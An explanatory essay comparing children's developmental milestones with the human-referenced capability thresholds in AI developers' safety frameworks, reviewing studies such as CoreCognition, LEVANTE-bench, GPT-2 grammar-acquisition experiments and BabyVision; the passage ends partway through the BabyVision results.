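# Human Developmental Milestones and Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks

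## Developmental milestones and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer ties levels of AI capability to the safeguards it will apply. The first appeared in late 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds. Each threshold is a level of ability in one risk area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

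Many thresholds are human-referenced, meaning that they work by comparison with a kind of person. One of OpenAI's biological thresholds concerns help for "novice" actors with a basic technical background. Microsoft's levels refer to experts with a PhD-level education and to medium-skilled people who have studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

A developmental milestone is an ability that most children show by a known age. If a child lacks one, doctors and parents have a reason to look more closely at the child's development. Children's abilities appear in a fairly stable order and tend to improve together, so people can infer a good deal about a child's other abilities from the presence or absence of one. AI developers also need to infer some abilities from others, since they cannot let a model help build a weapon to find out whether it can. But a model gets its abilities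 from training, and it may do well at tasks that people find hard while failing at tasks that people find easy.

The resemblance to child development is an interpretation, not something stated in any framework, and terms such as "novice" and "PhD" may just be convenient ways to describe a level of skill. Evidence can support or undermine a narrower claim, that human labels lead people to expect human patterns of ability. For instance, people might expect a model with one expert ability to have an expert's other abilities, or a model that fails a beginner's task to be unable to do an expert's. These expectations are reasonable if models' abilities do rise together.

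### Milestones in children

Abercrombie, Wiggins and Green, in *CDC's "Learn the Signs. Act Early."*, define milestones as skills that emerge over time and provide a foundation for more advanced ones. For example, a child says one word, then puts two words together, then talks in short sentences. They describe this sequence as predictable in most children, but limit this claim to those "living in the same cultural context", so even among humans the order depends on the population as well as on the skills.

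The CDC (2025), the US public health agency, lists each milestone on its checklists at an age by which at least 75% of children have reached it. Older versions used the median age for some milestones. Half of all children have not reached such a milestone by the stated age, so missing one is little reason for concern. Abercrombie and colleagues report that this led some parents to worry unnecessarily and gave others a reason to wait and see. Since the 2022 revision, at most a quarter of children miss a given milestone at the stated age, and the CDC advises that any miss should prompt discussion or action. A missed milestone is not a diagnosis, and the checklists do not replace a validated screening test, which is the next step if the concern remains.

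The data behind the checklists are limited. The reviewers for the revision found only 34 relevant articles, of which 24 gave the share of children who could do something by a given age. They matched 80% of the new milestones to at least one source, and had the most difficulty finding sources for social, emotional and cognitive milestones.

Motor milestones are better documented. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States and recorded when each child first reached six milestones, from sitting without support to walking alone. About 90% of the children reached five of the six in a common sequence. Timing varied far more than order, with the age of first walking alone ranging from 8.2 months at the 1st percentile to 17.6 months at the 99th.

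Crawling is the exception in the sequence. 4.3% of the children never crawled on hands and knees, although 99% of healthy children walk by about 18 months. Crawling usually comes before walking, but it cannot be a strict prerequisite. An ability can predict a later one without being necessary for it, and a tester who mistakes a predictor for a prerequisite will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a failure.

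### Cumulative order

A strict developmental sequence is a cumulative order, which psychologists call a Guttman scale. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* explains that, on such a scale, only children who have passed the easier tasks succeed on the harder ones.

A child who attempts four hypothetical tasks, A to D, ordered from easiest to hardest, can pass or fail each one, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. A cumulative order allows only five of them: no passes, A alone, A and B, A to C, or all four. In general, n tasks allow n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns. Under a cumulative order, the total score shows which tasks a child passed, so a child who passed three must have passed A, B and C and failed D.

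Suppose a language model fails A and passes B, C and D. Its total is also three, but its pattern is one of the eleven that are inconsistent with the order. Someone who reconstructed the answers from the total would get A and D wrong.

Researchers measure how well real data fit by counting such mistakes. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of individual answers that the total score predicts correctly, and the usual minimum is 0.90. *Assessing early childhood developmental functioning in the parental screening tool* (Ráczová, Urbánek and colleagues, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.90 for both the two-year-olds and the three-year-olds in a sample of 1,640 Slovak children aged 26 to 44 months. The children's caregivers answered "yes" or "not yet" to 20 items on movement, social behaviour, thinking, speech, self-care and readiness for kindergarten.

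Because the items were easy, this result is weaker evidence for a single order across quite different abilities than it appears. The younger children averaged 17.6 out of 20, so someone who predicted that every child would pass every item would be right 88% of the time. Using the order improves that by about two percentage points. About 40% of the younger children had perfect scores, which provide no evidence about sequence.

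Ráczová and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model, a looser and more realistic account in which order is a matter of probability. Each child has one ability, θ, and each item one difficulty, b, and the chance of a pass is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If this model fits, one number per child is enough to predict performance on blocks, stairs and sentences. The fit was acceptable on most of the usual measures, though one missed the cut-off the researchers had set. This is decent evidence that early abilities vary together, at least as caregivers report them and at the low end of the range, where a screening test needs to be sensitive.

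### Piaget's stages and uneven children

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made the best-known claim that children's abilities form a whole. He divided mental development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants know the world by sensing and acting on it. In the preoperational stage, up to about seven, children use words and images but reason from how things look. In the concrete operational stage, up to about eleven, they reason logically about objects they can see or handle. In the formal operational stage, from about eleven, they learn to reason about abstractions and hypotheses. Piaget thought each stage was a general structure of thought, which children should use in every task that requires it.

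Piaget's own results did not fit neatly into general stages. In a conservation task, an experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage and asks whether the two still contain the same amount. Children usually get this right at seven or eight. They tend to go wrong until nine or ten when asked whether the pieces still weigh the same, and until eleven or twelve when asked about volume (how far each piece would raise the water in a glass). The logic is the same each time, since nobody has added or removed any clay. Piaget called this lag between tasks of the same structure *horizontal décalage*. The term describes the unevenness but does little to explain it, and later psychologists treated the lag as a serious problem for the idea of general stages.

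Children's abilities are uneven, as those of machines are, but the unevenness in children follows a regular order. Child after child grasps conservation of amount before weight, and weight before volume. In AI, the term "jaggedness" means unevenness relative to that human pattern.

A recent set of experiments separates two questions about developmental "stages", whether abilities emerge in order and whether they emerge together. In *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, Schidelko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave 120 children aged three to eight two series of three tasks. One series tested whether children understood someone's false belief, then what one person thinks about another's thoughts, then thoughts with one more layer of nesting. The other tested whether they could think about open future possibilities, then how past events might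 have gone differently, then how someone might anticipate regret.

Within each series, the results of 83% of the children fitted a cumulative order for beliefs, and 85% did for time. With only three tasks and many failures at every age below eight, this is more convincing evidence of an order than a high coefficient on easy items would be. There was much less evidence of a link between the series. Once the researchers controlled for age, success on the simplest belief task had essentially no correlation with success on the simplest time task (r = −0.03). They found a modest correlation at the middle level (r = 0.26), but it disappeared when they repeated the test on other children with twice as many time trials. They caution that their tasks may have matched too poorly to reveal a real link.

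Taken at face value, the finding means that age explains much of the correlation between the two abilities. Eight-year-olds are better than four-year-olds at both kinds of task, so one ability predicts the other in a group of mixed ages, but only weakly among children of the same age.

The order can also differ between groups of children. A widely used five-task scale of understanding other minds starts with recognizing that people want different things and ends with recognizing that they can hide their feelings. *Same or different?*, a study of children with and without disabilities, notes that children with disabilities tend to develop these skills more slowly and that autistic children show a different pattern of answers from other groups. Because a norm from one group does not transfer intact even among human children, researchers should not assume that it transfers to a language model.

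### How a framework uses a capability threshold

Developers could have tied their safeguards to compute or risk thresholds instead of capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares the three. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is easy to measure. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm. It addresses harm most directly, and aviation regulators use this approach, but AI developers lack the long records of failures that those regulators draw on. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since the Forum considers capabilities an indirect proxy for risk but a more direct one than compute.

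Training compute is the closest thing an AI model has to an age. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable in general, much as children become more capable with age. The comparison is limited because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same abilities.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies, and the procedure is roughly the same in each. Staff and outside experts start with a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out how someone might use a model to cause it. They set the threshold at the abilities the model would need, then test models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer examines it more rigorously, strengthens its protections, and then decides whether the risk with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further. The Frontier Model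 Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this as an "if-then" structure, which lets developers plan for abilities that do not exist yet.

A milestone checklist has the same two steps, a simple sign and then a closer look, but the cause for concern is failure in a child and success in a model. Because a model's failure is reassuring, the dangerous mistake is to read too much into it.

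Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that frameworks already depend on an implicit "inability argument" that a model below the threshold is safe because it cannot do what the threshold describes. The judgement that a model has not reached a threshold relies on the tests it failed, so it is only as good as the link between those tests and the ability of concern.

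### Four uses of a human stage

"PhD-level" can mean quite different things in a sentence about AI, and each meaning needs different evidence.

It may describe the model's general level. OpenAI reportedly used a five-level scale of this sort internally, running from conversation through "PhD-level" reasoning to doing the work of a whole organisation. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* relays the account from Bloomberg. This use is the closest to Piaget's, and it makes sense only if a model's abilities are at similar enough levels for one label to cover them.

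A stage may instead be named after the worker the model could replace. METR lists automated AI research, which it describes as research "at an expert-human level", among the most common concerns in the policies. The label here refers to a job, which a model could do without resembling the person who holds it now, so the relevant evidence is whether the work gets done.

In many biological thresholds, a stage such as "novice" describes the user's skill level, not the model's. These thresholds concern uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of completing a task compared with other available resources. A model with uneven abilities can be dangerous even if it fails at simple things, because the user can do those. Excellent knowledge may still provide little uplift if the obstacle is the novice's lack of laboratory skill.

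Finally, a stage may describe the difficulty of a test. GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives scores of about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field and about 60% for the best models at the time. A model that reaches 80% has matched those people on those questions, but it may not be able to plan an experiment or notice that one has gone wrong, as one would expect of a person with the same score.

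These categories can be hard to separate in practice. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an ability that could enable a threat. The phrase could refer to a model's overall command of the subject or to its score on difficult questions, and a developer who tests the second may be tempted to report the first.

### Schoolchildren and "human level"

Direct comparisons of models with children come from popular writing. The most influential is in the same essay by Aschenbrenner, who likened OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. He expected another jump of similar size by 2027.

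He based the comparison on what had impressed people about each model at the time. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic, and GPT-4 beat most high school students in their exams. He called the comparison flawed and conceded that GPT-4 was still uneven. He thought most of the gaps came from obvious limits on how people were using the models, such as not giving them tools or room to reason step by step, and would close when developers removed those limits.

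He based his forecast on trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each of which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, and on the observation that models get better at many things as those inputs grow. This is a serious argument that abilities rise together. The forecast did not really need the comparison with schoolchildren.

The labels are weaker. By his own account, GPT-2 could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do, but it could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can. (The paragraph was the best of ten tries.) The label "preschooler" averages an ability below that stage with one above it. Other critics objected that preschoolers are defined by their capacity to learn almost anything, which GPT-2 lacked. A reply in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, listed the high school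 comparison as the first of the essay's leaps of faith.

An earlier, more general complaint was about the phrase "human level" itself. In the discussion *Taboo human level intelligence*, one contributor argued that the phrase suggests a single dimension of ability with a decisive point on it, when ability has many dimensions and the point may not be decisive. Another replied that the phrase is still useful for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people across a broad range of tasks.

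The essay *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* argues that the thresholds that matter for safety are abilities such as speeding up AI research or threatening a takeover. It describes the moment when AI surpasses humans at all relevant tasks, which many people watch for, as only a stand-in for these thresholds. The stand-in becomes worse as AI gets closer to them, according to the essay, because abilities improve at different rates. By the time a system has the last skill it needs for some dangerous task, it will probably be far beyond people in other skills and still behind them in many that the task does not require.

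Programs have beaten champions at chess and Go without skills that seemed to be prerequisites for doing so. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had a poorer feel for a position than their opponents, and won by searching through more moves. Go programs that could defeat the best players in a normal game turned out to have a blind spot that a much weaker player could exploit. An AI's inability to do something is therefore reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability.

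Safety frameworks largely avoid the problem of using a single level by setting separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research instead of waiting for "human-level AI". They now compare AI with humans within each area, where the same problem can recur on a smaller scale.

### What one failure rules out

A hypothetical example shows how large the difficulty could be. Suppose testers can't test a dangerous task directly, so they substitute an easy task from the same field. Of the 500 people who fail the easy task, 10 can do the dangerous one, compared with 20 of the 50 AI model versions that fail the easy task.

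| | Fail the easy task | Of these, can do the dangerous task | Confidence that a failure rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| Model versions | 50 | 20 | 60% |

The last column is one minus the share of exceptions, which gives 1 − 10/500 = 0.98 for the people who failed the test and 1 − 20/50 = 0.60 for the models that failed the same test. An examiner with long experience of people would be right to treat a person's failure as nearly conclusive, but would be wrong about two in every five of these model versions if they treated a model's failure the same way.

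The smaller sample also makes the estimate less precise. With 50 cases, a 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. This interval assumes that the 50 versions are independent, but successive releases from one developer share much of their training, so the real uncertainty is greater.

What an examiner can learn from a model's failure on an easy task also depends on how likely the model was to have the dangerous capability beforehand. Suppose 40% of the model versions that fail the easy task can do the dangerous one. If 40% of all versions can do the dangerous task, failing the easy one provides no evidence about the dangerous capability. If 80% of all versions can do it, the failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the remaining 40% chance is still far too high to rule it out.

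The invented numbers show only that the population matters, not that real models look like the second row. If models' abilities follow an order of their own, testers could learn it and regain most of the lost confidence. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes something similar, with frameworks setting their thresholds on "precursory capabilities", smaller skills without which a model could not perform the more dangerous action. If a skill is truly necessary, a model that lacks it also lacks the dangerous ability, regardless of the statistics for people.

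It is hard to establish that a skill is necessary. Pistillo acknowledges the objection that no one can draw up a complete list because researchers understand AI capabilities too poorly and the capabilities change too fast, and suggests starting with the skills on which experts already agree. But experts may agree on a skill because people need it, and models may not. In the motor development study, about one healthy child in 23 skipped crawling. Researchers would have to test models to find out how often they skip a skill that people usually need.

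## CoreCognition, a test ordered by childhood stages

Some researchers have looked for skipped skills directly, by giving AI models tasks adapted from child psychology. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, did this on a large scale with a test called CoreCognition, which they presented at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities, and they assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages. They gave the test to 230 multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text, and repeated it with 11 different prompts. (An appendix puts the number of models at 219, after they removed 12 whose answers were often unusable.)

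Li and colleagues hypothesized that models lack "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, space and other people that humans have from early childhood. They expected models to do worse on the abilities children develop earlier, roughly the reverse of what would happen if models developed in the order Piaget described.

### Scores by stage

All the questions are multiple-choice or true/false. A typical question about object permanence includes a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving the cups around. The model then has to identify where the ball is. Li and colleagues asked each question several times with the options in a different order and averaged the results, so that a model could not raise its score by tending to pick the first option.

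The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for three of the models. GPT-4o and o1 are from OpenAI, and QVQ-72B is from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Both o1 and QVQ-72B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | Sensorimotor | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
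| Continuity: objects stay whole across space and time | Sensorimotor | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Permanence: objects still exist when out of sight | Sensorimotor | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Spatiality: where things are relative to each other | Sensorimotor | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Perceptual constancy: a distant object has not shrunk | Sensorimotor | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Intuitive physics: how objects fall, move and collide | Concrete operational | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |
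| Perspective-taking: what someone else can see | Concrete operational | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 83.3 |
| Conservation: pouring water does not change its amount | Concrete operational | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Hierarchy: all roses are flowers, but not the reverse | Concrete operational | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 45.4 |
| Intentions: what someone is trying to do | Formal operational | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 30.7 |
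| Mechanical reasoning: how a device works | Formal operational | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 | 49.6 |
| Tool use: which object would achieve a goal | Formal operational | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Overall | | 87.0 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 |

GPT-4o scored 5 points higher than people on tool use but 35 points lower on object permanence. This is a dissociation, meaning success on one ability and failure on another that normally accompanies it in people. An adult who can choose the right tool for a job would normally also know that a hidden object still exists.

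Overall, o1, the best model, scored 12.1 points below people. GPT-4o scored 17.7 points below, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model that anyone can download, scored 18.7 points below. Li and colleagues give larger gaps in their text (15.9, 21.6 and 22.5 points), but those would require a human average of 90.8%, and the average in their table is 87.0%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current systems.

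The comparison group was adult online workers, not children. Adults are a reasonable standard for judging whether models lack something most people have, but their scores provide no evidence about the order in which abilities develop. Li and colleagues also made the questions harder than those psychologists give young children, reasoning that the models already had expert knowledge in many fields. A model that fails one of these questions has therefore not necessarily failed at something an infant could do.

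### Links between the abilities

Li and colleagues next looked at whether models that were good at one ability tended to be good at the others. For each pair of abilities, they calculated the correlation between scores across models, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Many correlations were below 0.4. Some groups of abilities had correlations above 0.65, and several later abilities were strongly related to each other. But permanence, spatiality, continuity, perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the early abilities do not support the later ones in models as they do in people.

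This conclusion is somewhat uncertain. If most models score close to chance on an ability, the differences between them are largely noise, which lowers every correlation. Li and colleagues also had no comparable figures for children. They assumed that the same abilities would be closely linked in humans, but Schidelko and colleagues found little connection between two kinds of reasoning after controlling for children's ages.

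Another result from the study supports the view that abilities rise together. Scores on most of the 12 abilities, including most of the early ones, strongly predicted the same models' scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine more advanced skills from SEED-Bench. The exceptions were two abilities, perspective-taking and intuitive physics, and one benchmark, a chart-reading test. It is a little odd that permanence predicted a model's results on public benchmarks but not its mechanical reasoning. This may be because a broad benchmark averages over many skills and so tracks a model's general quality, while a score for a single ability, based on a hundred or so questions, is noisier.

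Li and colleagues also fitted a line to scores against model size for each ability. The downloadable models ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Seven of the nine early abilities, all except perceptual constancy and hierarchy, improved significantly less with size than the formal operational ones did, and perspective-taking got worse. The models also differ in design and training data, so these lines do not isolate the effect of size, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger model is simply at a later stage of a child's development.

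Training models to reason did not help much either. On 10 of the 12 abilities, there was no statistically significant difference between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. Adding a short description of the concept behind each question helped more, raising accuracy by over 6%, the largest gain from any prompt Li and colleagues tried. The models therefore had knowledge that they failed to use on at least some questions, so a failure does not by itself prove inability.

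### Concept hacking

Correct answers can also be misleading, because a model may have learned the usual answer to a familiar type of question. To check for this, Li and colleagues devised a control they call concept hacking. They altered the images in 45 of their questions to reverse the correct answer, while keeping the wording and irrelevant details the same.

One original question is essentially whether a bridge shown running out to sea gets narrower. It only looks narrower because of the distance, but in the altered picture the bridge does taper. Someone who understands perceptual constancy should get both right. A model that gets only the original right has probably learned a shortcut, such as "things that appear to narrow with distance don't really narrow". Li and colleagues count a wrong answer to the original as a lack of core knowledge even if the model gets the altered version right,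 because a model that always judges by appearance would get that version right without understanding constancy.

Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Unlike people, almost none of the models did equally well on both. GPT-4o was among the models that scored high on the originals and below chance on the altered versions. When asked to explain its answer about the tapering bridge, it responded that the converging lines created an illusion, which was the right explanation for the other picture.

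This is good evidence that some high scores on CoreCognition overstate what the models understood. It is weaker evidence about any one ability, since the 45 pairs are spread over 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four each. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly take shortcuts instead of developing understanding, but they also report no straightforward relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to the altered pictures.

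### Which abilities are early?

The claim that models do worse on early abilities depends on which abilities count as early. CoreCognition places tool use in Piaget's formal operational stage, which starts at about eleven. This is strange, because toddlers can eat with spoons. Li and colleagues' own example of what a tool makes possible is a door handle, which most children can use years before that age. Their example of understanding intentions is realising that someone reaching for a cup wants a drink. They argue that a full understanding of intentions matures at around age 12, but they also cite a paper titled "Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions".

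The result depends heavily on these two assignments. The next table shows how many points each model scored below people in each stage, weighting the abilities within a stage equally. In the rows marked "moved", tool use and intentions count as sensorimotor abilities, which leaves mechanical reasoning as the only formal operational ability.

| | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
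|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as assigned | 13.3 | 28.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, moved | 8.3 | 28.7 | 10.2 |
| o1, as assigned | 14.0 | 14.9 | −3.1 |
| o1, moved | 8.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

With the original assignment of abilities to stages, both models score close to or above people on the last stage and well below them on the first. With the two abilities moved, GPT-4o is slightly further behind on the last stage than on the first, and o1's advantage on the last stage shrinks from about 17 points to about 6. Even with the original assignment, GPT-4o is furthest behind on the middle stage, and it matches people on boundary, one of the earliest abilities. The scores are clearer evidence of uneven abilities than of development in reverse.

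The models also differed in which abilities they were strong and weak at. Seven of the 30 models in the full results table scored between 24% and 35% on intentions, about what guessing among three or four options would produce. One of the seven, QVQ-72B, scored 83.3% on perspective-taking, compared with 43.1% for GPT-4o, even though Li and colleagues describe perspective-taking as a foundation for understanding intentions. Predicting QVQ-72B's pattern of skills from GPT-4o's would have given badly wrong results.

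Question format could also affect the results, because questions about tool use need only a single image, while those about conservation need video, which many models of the time handled poorly. Li and colleagues analysed single-image, multiple-image and video questions separately and found a similar pattern in each. This largely answers the concern about format for the overall trend, but not for permanence, which had fewer than ten single-image questions.

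The CoreCognition paper also considers whether machines need human core knowledge. Perhaps a machine can be intelligent without it, just as it can fly without flapping its wings. The paper suggests that any capable learner may need this knowledge, because other animals have some of it too. This is possible, but the models did well on many questions that were supposed to depend on the knowledge they lacked, which counts against a strict version of the claim.

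### Newer tests of early abilities

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses a simpler test of permanence, with videos of a ball under one of several cups that swap places a varying number of times. Most models were nearly perfect with no swaps, but their accuracy fell substantially after a single swap and soon reached the level of guessing. Because CoreCognition's permanence videos also involve shuffled cups, some of its low scores may reflect an inability to follow moving objects rather than a failure to grasp that hidden objects still exist. But the high scores with no swaps do not prove that the models grasp this, because the ball is visible at the start of the video and a model can answer from the opening frames alone.

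Google's Gemini 3 models failed the no-swap version. They often identified the right cup at first, then described a long series of swaps that had not happened and gave the wrong answer. They were nearly perfect again when asked where the ball had been at the start.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with actual children, using data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The models were given the same six kinds of task as the children: vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions, completing a pattern of shapes, and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned). They ranged from small downloadable models to OpenAI's GPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

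The results support both sides. Larger models were generally more accurate, and the order of difficulty of the six tasks tended to be closer to the children's for more accurate models. On mathematics, sentences and other people's beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models made mistakes like those of more able children. This is roughly what one would expect if models' abilities developed the way children's do.

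Every model was close to chance on mental rotation, and even the strongest were weak at completing patterns. Within a single task, how hard a question was for models only modestly matched how hard it was for children. In mathematics, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, and models with counting objects in a picture, though GPT 5.3 answered every mathematics question in that part of the analysis correctly.

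Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation well, so the gap is not a limit of AI in general. The strongest models of late 2026 are also newer than any in the study. The study adds to CoreCognition by providing evidence from real children, on tests that psychologists have validated, that task difficulty can be similar overall for children and models even when models fail completely at one skill.

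### The order in which language models learn grammar

All of these tests are run on finished models. Researchers can also pause training at regular intervals to test a model, which lets them follow the order in which it acquires skills more closely than they can in a child.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The copies differed only in their random starting values and the random order of the training text. Every 100 training steps, they tested each copy with 96 probes, most of them about grammar. Each probe has many pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. By the end of training, all the copies scored above chance on 64 of the probes.

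For each copy, they then ranked these 64 probes by how long the copy took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on each one. The average correlation between two copies' rankings was 0.74, so the copies learned in a similar order. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can learn in a stable order of their own, although these models had the same design and were trained on the same text.

The skills improved in parallel, some faster than others. In 95% of cases, performance on a probe was already improving within the first 300 steps, including on the probes that the models learned last. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would see the models pass the easier probe first and might think the harder skill depended on the easier one, even though both had been improving at the same time.

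Evanson and colleagues compared the models with children using an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers between 18 months and 6 years old. In the children's speech, simple sentences came first ("the boy sang"), then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses ("the boy that I saw sang"). Of the 48 copies of the model, 46 learned to match verbs with their subjects in these three kinds of sentence in the same order. Three skills can come in six orders, so about eight copies would have matched by chance.

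The match is impressive, but it has only three points. No other probes corresponded well to anything in the children's data. The children also had to produce a structure in conversation, while the models only had to prefer one sentence to another. The models may not have learned the hardest structure at all. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose "is" by matching the nearest noun. When the nearest noun differed in number from the subject, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of such cases right.

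The order also depends on what counts as learning a skill. In the three-stage comparison, a skill counted as learned once accuracy passed 55%. Under the other measure, it counted once the model reached 90% of its final accuracy. By that measure, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned, and one kind of long-distance question was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that the second measure is unreliable for skills that never reach high accuracy, because random fluctuations can push a model past the cut-off early. Developers also have to choose a cut-off when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

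In *DEVBENCH*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined whether models answer as children do, including when they are wrong. They compared models with children and adults on seven language tasks, and tracked one model, OpenCLIP, at 32 points in its training. On a vocabulary task with four pictures per word, OpenCLIP's answers were most like those of younger children early in training and most like those of older people later. On the tasks about meaning, its resemblance to people barely changed on one, rose and fell on another, and declined on a third, so the childlike progression did not extend to that part of language.

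### Disagreement over the parallels

Reviewers disagree about how significant such results are. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, sees "striking parallels" between models and children, and hopes that developers could watch for dangerous abilities as they form during training. Some of his evidence is weak support for this, because it comes from studies that asked finished models to talk like children of various ages. The models' language grew more complex with the age they were imitating, but this shows how well they can imitate children, not the order in which they learned. He also cites more relevant work on copies of models saved at different points in training, which found that their internal representations came to resemble those of a child's brain first and an adult's later.

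Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They argue that a similarity between a model's learning curve and a child's is only a correlation, and cannot by itself establish that the two change for the same reasons. They want researchers to alter the training data, its order or the model's design, and see whether the learning sequence changes as a theory predicts. Michael Frank, a psychologist who co-wrote the paper, also worked on LEVANTE-bench and DevBench.

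A likely alternative explanation is that both children and models learn common things first. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that simple sentences are both more frequent and less complex than nested ones, and that their experiment could not separate the two factors. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tests this idea for vocabulary, using models trained on about as much language as a child hears. The order in which these models learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn them beyond what each word's frequency, concreteness and word class already predicted. In a smaller analysis of 20 children, models trained on a child's own language environment were slightly worse than word frequency alone at predicting which words the child could say.

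Chemla and Nefdt (2024) raise a different objection in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*. Companies and researchers have tried a vast number of models and kept the ones that did well on benchmarks, so a surviving model may resemble people because its makers selected it for that. By the same reasoning, the gaps models show on CoreCognition may be temporary. Li and colleagues recommend teaching models core knowledge before the main training, and a developer who did so could produce a model that passed the early tests without following a child's path.

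Even if models acquire abilities in an order of their own, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) suggests that the order may not carry over from one model to the next. Models trained on text of adults speaking to children learned verb meanings well before grammar, but those trained on written text learned the two closer together. Testers who had worked out the order from one model would have to check it again whenever the developer changed the training data.

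## BabyVision and Humanity's First Exam

Comparisons between models and children can also go out of date within months. In January 2026, most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on a short version of BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills. By July, the best model with access to the programming language Python scored within four points of adults on the full test.

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out to test skills that people develop before or alongside language, an aim close to CoreCognition's. They drew up 22 types of question from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then collected about 4,000 images that might suit them. Annotators wrote the questions, and two experts had to agree that each answer was unambiguous and came mostly from looking at the picture. This left 388 questions. About two-thirds require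 a written answer instead of a choice between options, so models gain little from guessing.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question. The children took a 20-question version, short enough for a 45-minute class. The 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all came from the same school.

### The first results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the full test for adults and three of the models. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of all the models.

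| Skill | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination (8 types) | Find the one figure that differs from the rest | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Visual tracking (5 types) | Follow a line through a tangle | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception (5 types) | Count the blocks in a stack | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Pattern recognition (4 types) | Choose the shape that continues a rotation | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
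| All 388 questions | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

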